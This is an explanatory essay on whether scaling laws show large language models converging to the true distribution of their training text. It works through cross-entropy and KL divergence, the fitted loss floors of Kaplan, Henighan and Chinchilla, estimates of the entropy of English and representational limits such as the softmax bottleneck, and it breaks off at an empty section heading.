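# Do scaling laws show that large language models converge to the true distribution of their data?

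## What does it mean for a model to match the true distribution?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots, takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Since about 2020, researchers have plotted how the average prediction error of language models falls as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. The regular curves they found are called scaling laws. Many people conclude from these curves that a large enough model would reproduce the probabilities in its data exactly, and some also expect its answers to be true. To judge either conclusion, we need to define precisely what it means for one set of probabilities to match another.

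### Tokens, contexts and the source of the text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then takes the text so far, called the context, and outputs the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more comes next. For example, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable after the context "the cat sat on the" (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026, *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*). To produce a longer text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

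The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Small research models have tens of millions of parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. (N usually denotes the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.) Each training step changes the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets more probability. A model with no other training is called a base model. Companies train their chatbots further, for instance to follow instructions, and this post-training changes the probabilities again, so the idea of matching the data applies to base models.

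Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, treats a language as a probability distribution over sequences of words, and a language model as another distribution built to approximate it. The distribution the text comes from is the data distribution, and the probabilities it gives to each continuation of a given context are the true conditional distribution. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) defines a perfect match as one where the model's next-token distribution $P_\theta(X|c)$ equals the true one, $P^*(X|c)$, for every context $c$. "True" here refers to how the text is distributed, not to whether it is correct, so if most writers get some question wrong, the true conditional distribution puts most of its probability on the wrong answer.

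The true distribution differs from the empirical distribution, which is how often each token follows a given context in the training text, as a fraction of the times that context occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studies the empirical distribution, which matters because a model free to output anything would get the lowest possible training loss by copying it. But most contexts of twenty tokens or more occur only once, even in an enormous collection. For example, one context in Izzo's data ends "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" and occurs once, so the empirical distribution gives 100% to whatever token happened to follow. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on that collection spread its probability about as widely as an even split over 470 tokens, and its distribution is surely a better estimate of what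 another writer might have put.

So "the true distribution" nearly always means a process that the training text was sampled from and that could have produced other texts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* by assuming that every sentence in the training text is an independent draw from one source. Nobody can observe such a source, and real text fits the assumption only roughly because it contains quotations, duplicates and changes of author.

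### The loss and what it contains

Base models are trained and evaluated on their cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that occurred. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum being averaged, one given 0.7 adds 0.357, and one given 0.3 adds 1.204. These values are in nats because they use natural logarithms; base-2 logarithms would give bits.

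Fix one context and write $p(x)$ for the true probability of the next token $x$ and $q(x)$ for the model's. The expected loss is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x).$$

A model that matched the data perfectly would have $q = p$, and would still have a loss of

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

This is the entropy of the data in that context. It is zero when only one continuation is possible and grows as the possibilities multiply. Since $\ln q = \ln p - \ln(p/q)$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

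$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the extra loss that comes from predicting with $q$ in place of $p$. It can never be negative. Because $\ln z \le z-1$ for every positive $z$, the sum of $p\ln(q/p)$ is at most the sum of $q-p$, which is zero, and the two sides are equal only when $q = p$ throughout. Averaging over contexts, with each weighted by how often it comes up, gives the identity on which most of the argument about convergence turns:

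$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy of the data} + \text{average KL divergence}.$$

Suppose a question in the data is followed by answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and a model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. The entropy of the true distribution is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$ nats, and the model's loss is $-0.9\ln 0.7 - 0.1\ln 0.3 = 0.441$ nats. The difference, 0.116 nats, is the KL divergence. Calculating it directly gives the same total, since A contributes $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.226$ and B contributes $0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) = -0.110$.

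| Model's probabilities for A and B | Loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.441 | 0.116 |
| 99.5% and 0.5% | 0.534 | 0.209 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 |

The overconfident model, which gives A a probability of 99.5%, correctly ranks A above B but has a higher average loss than the model that gives A 70%. This is because B occurs one time in ten, and each time the overconfident model's loss is 5.3 nats.

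A model's loss alone does not show how far the model is from the true distribution, because the loss is the sum of the data's entropy and the model's KL divergence from the true distribution. A model with a loss of 0.44 nats could be perfect, since a question on which the data split 84 to 16 has an entropy of 0.44 nats. Calculating the divergence from the loss requires knowing the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls estimating the entropy of natural text directly from raw counts computationally infeasible and uses trained models' losses instead. Those losses are upper bounds on the entropy, because the KL divergence cannot be negative.

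Comparing two models is much easier because the entropy depends only on the data, so it cancels. On the same text with the same tokens, the difference in expected loss is exactly the difference in average KL divergence. This is also why developers can train a model towards a distribution they do not know. As Resnik explains, cross-entropy on a very large sample of text can substitute for the KL divergence, which nobody can measure directly.

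### From single tokens to whole answers

The answer to a question is rarely a single token, and a model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. For example, the probability of "It is Ottawa" after a question is the probability of "It", times that of "is" given "It", times that of "Ottawa" given "It is". *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) states that repeated next-token prediction defines a distribution over whole sequences, and that every distribution over sequences corresponds to some next-token predictor. A model that gives the true next-token probabilities in every context therefore gives the true probabilities of whole texts.

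The same answer can be worded in many ways, so a distribution over token sequences is not yet a distribution over answers. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a coin toss, where a model may assign some of its probability to "heads" and some to "the coin landed on heads". Adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning gives the model's answer distribution.

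Adding the probabilities of all the strings that give the same answer can change which answer is most likely. In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Canada gives 0.30 to "Toronto", 0.25 to "Ottawa" and 0.20 to "It". After "It" it gives 0.9 to "is", and after "It is" it gives 0.8 to "Ottawa" and 0.1 to "Toronto". If we ignore the token that ends an answer, the most likely single string is "Toronto". But "It is Ottawa" has probability 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, which raises Ottawa's total to 0.394, while "It is Toronto" adds only 0.018 to Toronto's, for a total of 0.318.

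Sorting wordings into answers takes judgement. Wagner and Abend, for example, ask where "probably heads" should go and have no neat answer. Merging wordings also discards information, so it can reduce the KL divergence between model and data but never increase it. A model can therefore match the data's distribution over answers while phrasing them differently, and some of the fall in its loss during training comes from better phrasing, with no change in the answers. A and B in the worked example are best read as answers in this sense, with the probabilities of their wordings already added together.

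### The assumption, and three claims that run together

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves in which the loss falls towards a constant as models grow. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the part that shrinks with model size as the KL divergence. This interpretation, they write, requires assuming that "an infinitely large transformer could model the data distribution exactly" (a transformer is the kind of neural network in nearly all current language models). They also take the amount of data to infinity before model size and computing power, so that the infinite model has no finite sample to overfit.

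Their interpretation relies on this assumption. Suppose that ever larger models of the 90-to-10 question approached an 80-to-20 split but never got past it. Their losses would follow a smooth curve that flattens at 0.362 nats, and anyone who took that value for the entropy would overestimate it by 0.037 nats. Henighan and colleagues argue that their fits support the interpretation, since the curves hold even where very little reducible loss remains. That is some evidence, but it comes from images, video and mathematics problems; they had no meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. *All or None* (2024) states the assumption as a conditional: if two models have enough capacity to represent the data distribution, then training them to the optimum makes both equal to it. The paper adds that there may be no finite size at which a model has enough capacity.

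In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tried to separate uncertainty that more knowledge would remove (what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in") from uncertainty in the text itself (what follows "Vänern is"). They needed a stand-in for the true distribution and used a larger model, on the assumption, "validated by scaling laws", that larger models trained with more computing power are better proxies for the truth. This is sound as a comparison of averages, because a lower loss on the same text means a smaller average KL divergence from the true distribution. But the larger model can still be far from that distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models also lack some knowledge, and Zucchet and colleagues (2026), who used a 13-billion-parameter model for the same purpose, describe it as "itself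 far from the true distribution of natural text".

*GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree* (Ning, Yao and colleagues, 2025) claims outright that language models converge to the distribution of their data. It compares the predictions of four models of up to 6 billion parameters with word frequencies in the training text, and finds that the larger models come closer. For example, one model gave "you" a probability of 0.45 after "If", and the frequency in the text was 0.44. But the paper also shows models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters both naming Toronto as the capital of Canada, so a plain factual error persisted alongside the progress towards the data's frequencies. These models are small by present standards, and the comparison starts from 26 common opening words, where frequencies are easy to learn.

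The most ambitious version of the claim leaves out the data. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post that disputes this version, describes the argument that next-token prediction could lead to superintelligence because its limit is the ability to predict everything. By this reasoning, a model has to learn arithmetic to predict "9" after "5 + 4=", and the same goes for harder skills. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects to the related habit of evaluating models as though enough scale could make them perfectly reliable at any task.

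At least three claims are in play in these passages:

- As models and their training data grow, the average loss falls.
- As they grow, the model's distribution approaches the true conditional distribution, so that the KL divergence goes to zero.
- The model's answers are factually correct.

Measurements can show that the loss falls as models grow, at least over the range of sizes people have trained. Showing convergence also requires an argument that the loss falls all the way to the entropy, which depends on what the models can represent and what training can find. Even then, the loss is an average over contexts, and a particular question may contribute very little to it.

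The identity doesn't include the facts about the world that determine whether an answer is correct. If A is the right answer in the worked example, a model that matches the data perfectly and samples its answers is wrong 10% of the time, while the overconfident model is wrong 0.5% of the time despite its much worse loss. If B is right, the perfect match is wrong 90% of the time. Wagner and Abend draw the same distinction with a coin that favours heads. A model of text should give "heads" as often as people write it in that context, which may reflect a habit of writing "heads" more than the coin itself. A model meant to guess correctly as often as possible should answer "heads" every time. A user may instead want to know the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

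A falling loss may still be relevant to how well a model performs tasks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left open whether continued improvement in loss would carry over to language tasks. Henighan and colleagues found that it did carry over for images. After further training to classify pictures, larger models kept making fewer errors, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling. They learned this by measuring classification errors, because the flattening loss curve gave no reason to expect it.

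## What do scaling laws measure, and where does the loss level off?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's average loss from its number of parameters, its number of training tokens or the amount of computation used to train it. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes, record the loss each one reaches and fit a curve to the results. Because the loss is the entropy of the data plus the average KL divergence, a curve that levelled off exactly at the entropy would describe models converging to the true distribution, but the first scaling law's curve didn't level off.

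### A law with no floor

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When neither data nor training time held the models back, the loss in nats per token closely followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

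This is a power law, so every doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95. The loss also followed power laws in the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and in computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives 2.30 nats. It gives 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and half a nat at about $8\times 10^{17}$, and it approaches zero as the parameter count grows further. Real models can't reach a loss near zero, because that would mean that the context almost always determines the next token. So the law has to fail somewhere, even though it fitted the data over about six orders of magnitude. Kaplan's team wrote that the trends "must eventually level off", since language has non-zero entropy, but their measurements showed no bend to indicate where.

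The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" hint at where the loss levels off. As efficient training was understood at the time, the amount of data should grow only as about the 0.26 power of compute. Under the data law, the loss then falls roughly as $C^{-0.03}$, where $C$ is compute, while under the compute law it falls as $C^{-0.050}$. At some scale, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. The paper conjectures that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warns that the crossing point could easily move by a factor of ten in either direction.

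### The strongest case for convergence comes from tiny pictures

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues added a constant to the power law, so that the loss falls towards a floor instead of zero:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $x$ can be parameters, data or compute, and $L_\infty$ is the constant that they read as the entropy of the data.

Their best evidence comes from photographs that they shrank to 8 by 8 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the model predicts these one at a time, so a picture is a sequence of 192 tokens. The fitted law is

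$$L(N) = 3.12 + \left(\frac{N}{80}\right)^{-0.24}$$

nats per token. With a billion parameters the second term is 0.0198, and multiplying by 192 gives 3.8 nats for the whole picture. The floor is about 599 nats per picture, so by this estimate the model's predictions carry less than 1% of avoidable loss. Henighan and colleagues call such models "nearly perfect". The power law also held all the way down to these small gaps, which is what one would expect if the floor were in the right place.

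The same fits give a much larger gap for slightly larger pictures:

| Picture size (pixels) | Tokens | Fitted floor (nats per token) | Gap at 1 billion parameters (nats per token) | Gap (nats per picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 3.12 | 0.020 | 3.8 |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 2.64 | 0.036 | 28 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.20 | 0.116 | 356 |

Even for thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, reducing the gap to 4 nats per image would take roughly $10^{15}$ times as many parameters, if the fitted curve held that far.

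Even the result for the smallest pictures is less certain than it looks, because a small error in the floor can greatly change the gap between the model's loss and the floor. Henighan and colleagues estimated the floor again from how the loss changed with the amount of data and with compute, and got 599 and 602 nats per picture. They present this as a consistency check, and it is a good one for the entropy, since the two estimates agree to within half a percent. But the gap for the billion-parameter model is only about 4 nats. If the true floor is 602, the model is less than 1 nat away from it. If the true floor is a few nats below 599, the model is about twice as far away as the fit implies.

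They gave no floor for the loss on text, and so no estimate of text's entropy. Even with results from models as large as GPT-3, their law for language is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.070.

### Two floors for the same models

The first widely used floor for language came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

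$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

In their derivation, $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. They found $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, and wrote that $E$ "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". They used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and people now call these formulas the Chinchilla scaling laws.

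Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 is close to the 1.7 that Kaplan's team had conjectured. I wouldn't give this agreement much weight, because the earlier figure assumed that data should grow much more slowly than compute, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow equally fast. Data then grows as the square root of compute, and under the 2020 data law the loss falls as about $C^{-0.048}$. This is nearly parallel to the compute law, so the two laws no longer have a nearby crossing to interpret.

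Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered the losses of 245 training runs, to within about 0.01, from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their best fit has the same form, but with $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical 100 billion tokens.

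The table below applies each set of constants to a model of Chinchilla's size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with very little data per parameter from their main fit, and the last row shows the result with those runs included.

| Constants | Floor $E$ | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |
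| Refit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Refit with the five outliers | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.01 |

If the model had infinitely many parameters, the parameter term would vanish. Trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, it would still be 0.16 nats per token above the floor by the original constants, or 0.08 nats above a different floor by the refit. The two floors are about 0.13 nats apart, roughly the size of the gaps they would be used to measure. In the earlier example, the model that gave 70% to an answer whose true probability was 90% had a gap of 0.116 nats.

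The original constants and the main refit differ much less in the total loss they predict, 1.94 and 1.97 nats respectively. A fit with a lower floor and a larger data term can still pass close to every measured point, and the difference becomes visible only far beyond the measurements.

### Why the fitted floor need not be the entropy

Hoffmann and colleagues define $E$ as the entropy in their derivation, but they estimate it by finding the constant that makes the rest of the loss best fit a sum of two power laws. The estimate equals the entropy only if a large enough model can remove all of its avoidable error and that error follows the assumed power laws.

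Henighan and colleagues report a case where the entropy is known and the fitted constant doesn't match it. They trained models on mathematics problems, where the question determines the answer, so the answers have zero entropy. On test problems harder than those in training, the loss still followed a power law plus a constant. The constant was 0.28 nats per token when they fitted against model size and 0.14 when they fitted against compute, all of it error. The test is unusual because these problems lie outside the training distribution, and a training setting may have distorted the compute fit. But no one could have told from the curve's shape that its floor was not an entropy.

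We can also make the opposite mistake and treat an error that shrinks very slowly as a constant. Suppose that 0.3 nats of the apparent floor for language were really an error that falls as $N^{-0.02}$. Between the smallest and largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, it would shrink by about 0.03 nats, which is the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues give for $E$. A fit could easily include this error in the constant, and the entropy would then be 0.3 nats below the fitted floor. Unlike the 80-to-20 model's error in the earlier example, this one would eventually disappear with scale, but the available data would look much the same. A fitted floor can also be too low. The 2020 law in effect has a floor of zero, and it fitted its data very well.

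Different constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can fit the same training runs equally well but give very different predictions at larger scales. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic constants differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

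Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the usual procedure missed the best achievable fit by between 2% and 180%. But better fitting doesn't necessarily remove it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants, both within 1% of the best possible fit, that gave compute requirements that differed by a factor of 75. Estimating the loss floor requires the same kind of extrapolation, extended to infinite scale.

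Predictions from scaling laws also depend on which runs are fitted and which formula is assumed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicted the larger runs poorly, and the predictions got worse as the difference in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one large set of runs both formulas explain over 99% of the variation, but the new formula's errors were about a third as large when predicting bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss for a given amount of compute bends slightly on a logarithmic plot, so that small models and large models give different projections, but they left the bend for future work.

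None of this has bothered developers very much, because they mainly use the formula to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the calculation, which expresses $D$ in terms of compute and $N$, differentiates the loss with respect to $N$ and sets the result to zero. Differentiating removes the constant $E$, which is the loss floor, so the formula can give a good split even when its estimate of $E$ is quite wrong.

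### Estimates of the entropy of English

An independent estimate of the entropy would settle which floor to believe. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the oldest one by having people guess English text one character at a time. He got about 1 bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) repeats the exercise with a language model as the guesser and gets 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is consistent with Shannon's figure.

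The fitted floors are well below this figure of 1 bit per character. Tokens in the 2020 paper averaged 4.3 characters, so floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token are about 0.57 and 0.61 bits per character. The conversion is approximate because Hoffmann and colleagues tokenized their text differently. The floors are consistent with the higher figure because a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, which could be 0.6 or lower. But an upper bound of 1 bit doesn't show which of the two floors is more accurate.

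There is also no single floor, because its value depends on the tokenizer and the text. A loss in nats per token changes with the tokenizer, which is why *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* says its scale constants have no fundamental meaning. Converting to bits per character mostly removes this dependence, but the loss still depends on the text. Chinchilla's training mixture was 45% web pages and 30% books, with the rest made up of news, code, Wikipedia and a second web collection called C4, and a mixture with different proportions would have a different entropy. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to 54 runs on C4 alone and found a floor of 1.87 nats per token, compared with Chinchilla's 1.69. The difference presumably comes partly from the text and partly from the fitting, and I see no way to separate the two using these numbers.

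The entropy of the next token also falls as the context grows, because someone who has read the last thousand words of a story can guess the next one better than someone who has read only the last ten. Shannon's results suggested that it stops falling after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds structure in English that extends over longer distances, and that models learn it only gradually during training.

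Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues measured this decline for *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. Write $H_n$ for the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, and $H_\infty$ for its limit as the context becomes unlimited. They assume that

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

They estimated $H_n$ from the losses of trained models, after checking that these losses levelled off as the training data grew. They found $\gamma = 0.325$ for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. With the Wikipedia exponent, making the context ten times as long still leaves 54% of the excess over $H_\infty$. The lowest loss possible for a model that can see only 1,024 tokens, like most of those in the 2020 study, is therefore above the entropy of text with unlimited context. Such a model could match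 the true distribution given those 1,024 tokens and still have a higher loss than a model that also uses earlier text.

They also use the exponent to explain why more data helps. A model can learn to use a correlation between distant tokens only if it is stronger than the noise in the training sample, which is about $1/\sqrt{P}$ for $P$ training tokens. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlation between two tokens weakens roughly as $n^{-0.94}$ with the distance $n$ between them, so doubling the distance a model can use takes about 3.7 times as much data. Each extension of the usable context lowers the entropy of the next token given that context. Combining the two exponents, they predict that the excess loss will fall as $P^{-0.141}$ on Wikipedia and $P^{-0.185}$ on TinyStories, and the losses of the models they trained agree well with both predictions.

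This is the most convincing explanation of a data exponent I know of, because nothing in it is adjusted to match the loss curves. It is less helpful for finding the floor, $H_\infty$. The measurements do not locate it, because the tests reach only a few tens of tokens of usable context and the team estimated $\gamma$ without first subtracting a limiting value. The team also warns that running a model on text from outside its training corpus cannot be expected to reveal the entropy of the training distribution, which limits what one can learn by testing an existing model on English books.

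### How fast the gap closes

Even if we knew the floor and it was the entropy, the terms $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $B/D^{\beta}$ would still be above zero for every finite model. With $\alpha = 0.34$, cutting the parameter term to a tenth takes $10^{1/0.34}$, or about 870, times as many parameters. A model of Chinchilla's size would have to grow from 70 billion parameters to 61 trillion. Cutting the data term to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as many tokens with the original constants, or about 540 times as many with the refitted ones.

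Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so shrinking both loss terms tenfold would take about 3 million times the compute with the original constants, or 400,000 times with the refitted ones. Another tenfold reduction would multiply the compute by the same factor again.

These multiples assume that training methods stay the same, but in practice developers keep improving them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, which is the loss in another form (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's record. The loss falls over time in both, which is good evidence that average loss has kept falling in leading models. But both records plot loss by date, and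 successive models can differ in their methods as well as their size, so we can't tell from these curves how much of the remaining loss is reducible.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the exponents are too small for scaling to make these models reliable enough for science. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error falls as the square root of the number of samples, so an error ten times smaller takes 100 times the work, which scientists already consider demanding. For language models, they treat the loss as the error and use 0.1 as a generous exponent, based on the 2020 laws. An error ten times smaller then takes $10^{10}$ times the resources, or $10^{20}$ times with the compute exponent of 0.05.

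The arithmetic is right, but the argument should include a floor on the loss, and the 2020 laws have none. Coveney and Succi's chart shows the loss falling from 1 to 0.1 as models grow from $10^{14}$ to $10^{24}$ parameters. A loss of 0.1 nats per token is about a seventeenth of Hoffmann and colleagues' floor. If that floor is anywhere near the entropy, no model could reach 0.1, not even a perfect model of the data. Only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, can shrink tenfold, and the 2022 constants imply that this would take at most a few million times the compute.

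Leaving out the floor is also part of the reason the exponents look so small. On a logarithmic plot of Hoffmann and colleagues' curve with unlimited data, the total loss falls with a slope of 0.107 at 100 million parameters and 0.059 at a billion, on either side of the 0.076 in the 2020 law. The reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.34 throughout, but the total falls more slowly because most of it is constant.

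Coveney and Succi also concede that the loss is a "pseudo-metric", since zero loss may not be a desirable target and a slight misprediction of the next word often does no harm. A tenfold cut in the loss therefore need not produce a tenfold cut in wrong answers, which is what a scientist would care about.

Their pessimism about compute is still justified, though less strongly. Even with the more favourable refit, making the gap ten times smaller takes 400,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times for the Monte Carlo method.

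## Under what conditions would a growing model converge?

We can't tell from the fitted curves whether the gap between a model and the true distribution ever closes, because curves with different floors fit the same losses. But we can ask what causes the gap and under what conditions each cause would disappear.

The models of a given size may be unable to express the true distribution, the training text may be too short to show which of them is best, or training may fail to find the one that fits the text best. Write $L(q)$ for the expected loss of a model $q$ on new text and $H$ for the entropy of the data. Let $q_N$ be the best possible model with $N$ parameters, $\hat q$ the model of that size that best fits the $D$ training tokens, and $\bar q$ the model that training actually produces. The average KL divergence of the finished model is then

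$$L(\bar q)-H=\underbrace{L(q_N)-H}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat q)-L(q_N)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(\bar q)-L(\hat q)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

In the earlier example, the answer to the question is A 90% of the time in the data. Suppose that models of some size can give A a probability of at most 80%, that the best fit to a small sample gives it 70%, and that training stops when the model gives it 60%. The three errors are then 0.04, 0.08 and 0.11 nats, for a total gap of 0.23 nats.

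| Error | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Approximation | As $N$ grows, some model of that size comes arbitrarily close to the true distribution |
| Estimation | $D$ grows without limit, fast enough for the size of the model, and the text keeps coming from the same source |
| Optimisation | Training finds a model that fits the text as well as the best one does |

The optimisation error can be negative, because a model that has not reached the best fit to its training text may predict new text better than one that has.

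Hoffmann and colleagues combined estimation and optimisation error in the data term of their formula. Based on theory for simpler settings, they expected the approximation error to shrink as $N^{-1/2}$ and the data term to shrink no faster than $D^{-1/2}$. Both fitted exponents were smaller than one half. Both terms go to zero in the formula because Hoffmann and colleagues chose power laws for them, so the formula isn't evidence that the actual errors do.

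### What a transformer can represent

In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors. The sequences have a fixed length, and each token is a vector of $d$ numbers within a bounded range. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, as long as there are enough layers.

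The proof divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes and replaces the function with one that is constant inside each cube. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence, so the "I" in "I am happy" gets a different number from the "I" in "I am Bob". The remaining layers turn each number into the required output. The result is essentially a very large lookup table. For cubes of width $\delta$, the construction uses about $\delta^{-d}$ attention layers, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector. That is ten billion layers if $d$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.1, and in real models $d$ is in the thousands.

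The theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them. And it bounds the average error over a continuous space of inputs, which doesn't limit the error at the finitely many points that actual token sequences occupy.

This matters for Jiang's (2023) *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which uses the theorem in a proof that language models converge. Jiang treats it as an immediate corollary that a transformer can give exactly the right output for every token sequence, but that takes a further argument, though probably not a difficult one. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites results on memorisation showing that the number of arbitrary patterns a simpler kind of network can fit exactly grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

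Memorisation alone would take far too many parameters, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible contexts of twenty tokens, and a model that stored an unrelated distribution for each would need at least that many parameters. A model of realistic size can get close to the true distribution only if language is regular enough for a far smaller network to reproduce it. The falling loss suggests that much of language is this regular, but universal approximation doesn't establish whether all of it is.

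### The softmax bottleneck

The last layer of a language model imposes a limit of its own. The network summarises the context $c$ as a vector $h_c$, and each token $x$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $w_x$ of the same width. A function called the softmax turns their products into probabilities:

$$q(x\mid c)=\frac{e^{h_c\cdot w_x}}{\sum_y e^{h_c\cdot w_y}}.$$

Suppose the width is one, so these vectors are single numbers, and three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1. The most likely token is the one with value 1 when $h_c$ is positive and the one with value −1 when $h_c$ is negative. The token with value 0 can never be the single most likely, no matter how many layers come before this step.

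In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang and colleagues describe the general case. A model's log probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. By the softmax formula, each entry is $h_c\cdot w_x$ minus a number that is the same for every token in the row. With vectors of width $d$, every row is therefore a combination of the same $d+1$ rows, which means the table has rank at most $d+1$. If the table of true log probabilities has a higher rank, no setting of the parameters can match it exactly. Yang and colleagues argue that the true table for natural language very likely has a higher rank than the widths in use allow, because the next word depends on context in so many ways. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted mixture of several, which removes this limit on the rank, and got lower losses.

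The bottleneck rules out an exact match at a given width, but a wide model may still come very close. The bottleneck disappears once the width is one less than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, if not sooner. So it doesn't prevent convergence, as long as the growing model gets wider and not only deeper.

The context window has to grow too. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) explains that a model with unlimited parameters and data can only reach the lowest loss possible with the tokens it can see.

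### Probabilities that are too costly to compute

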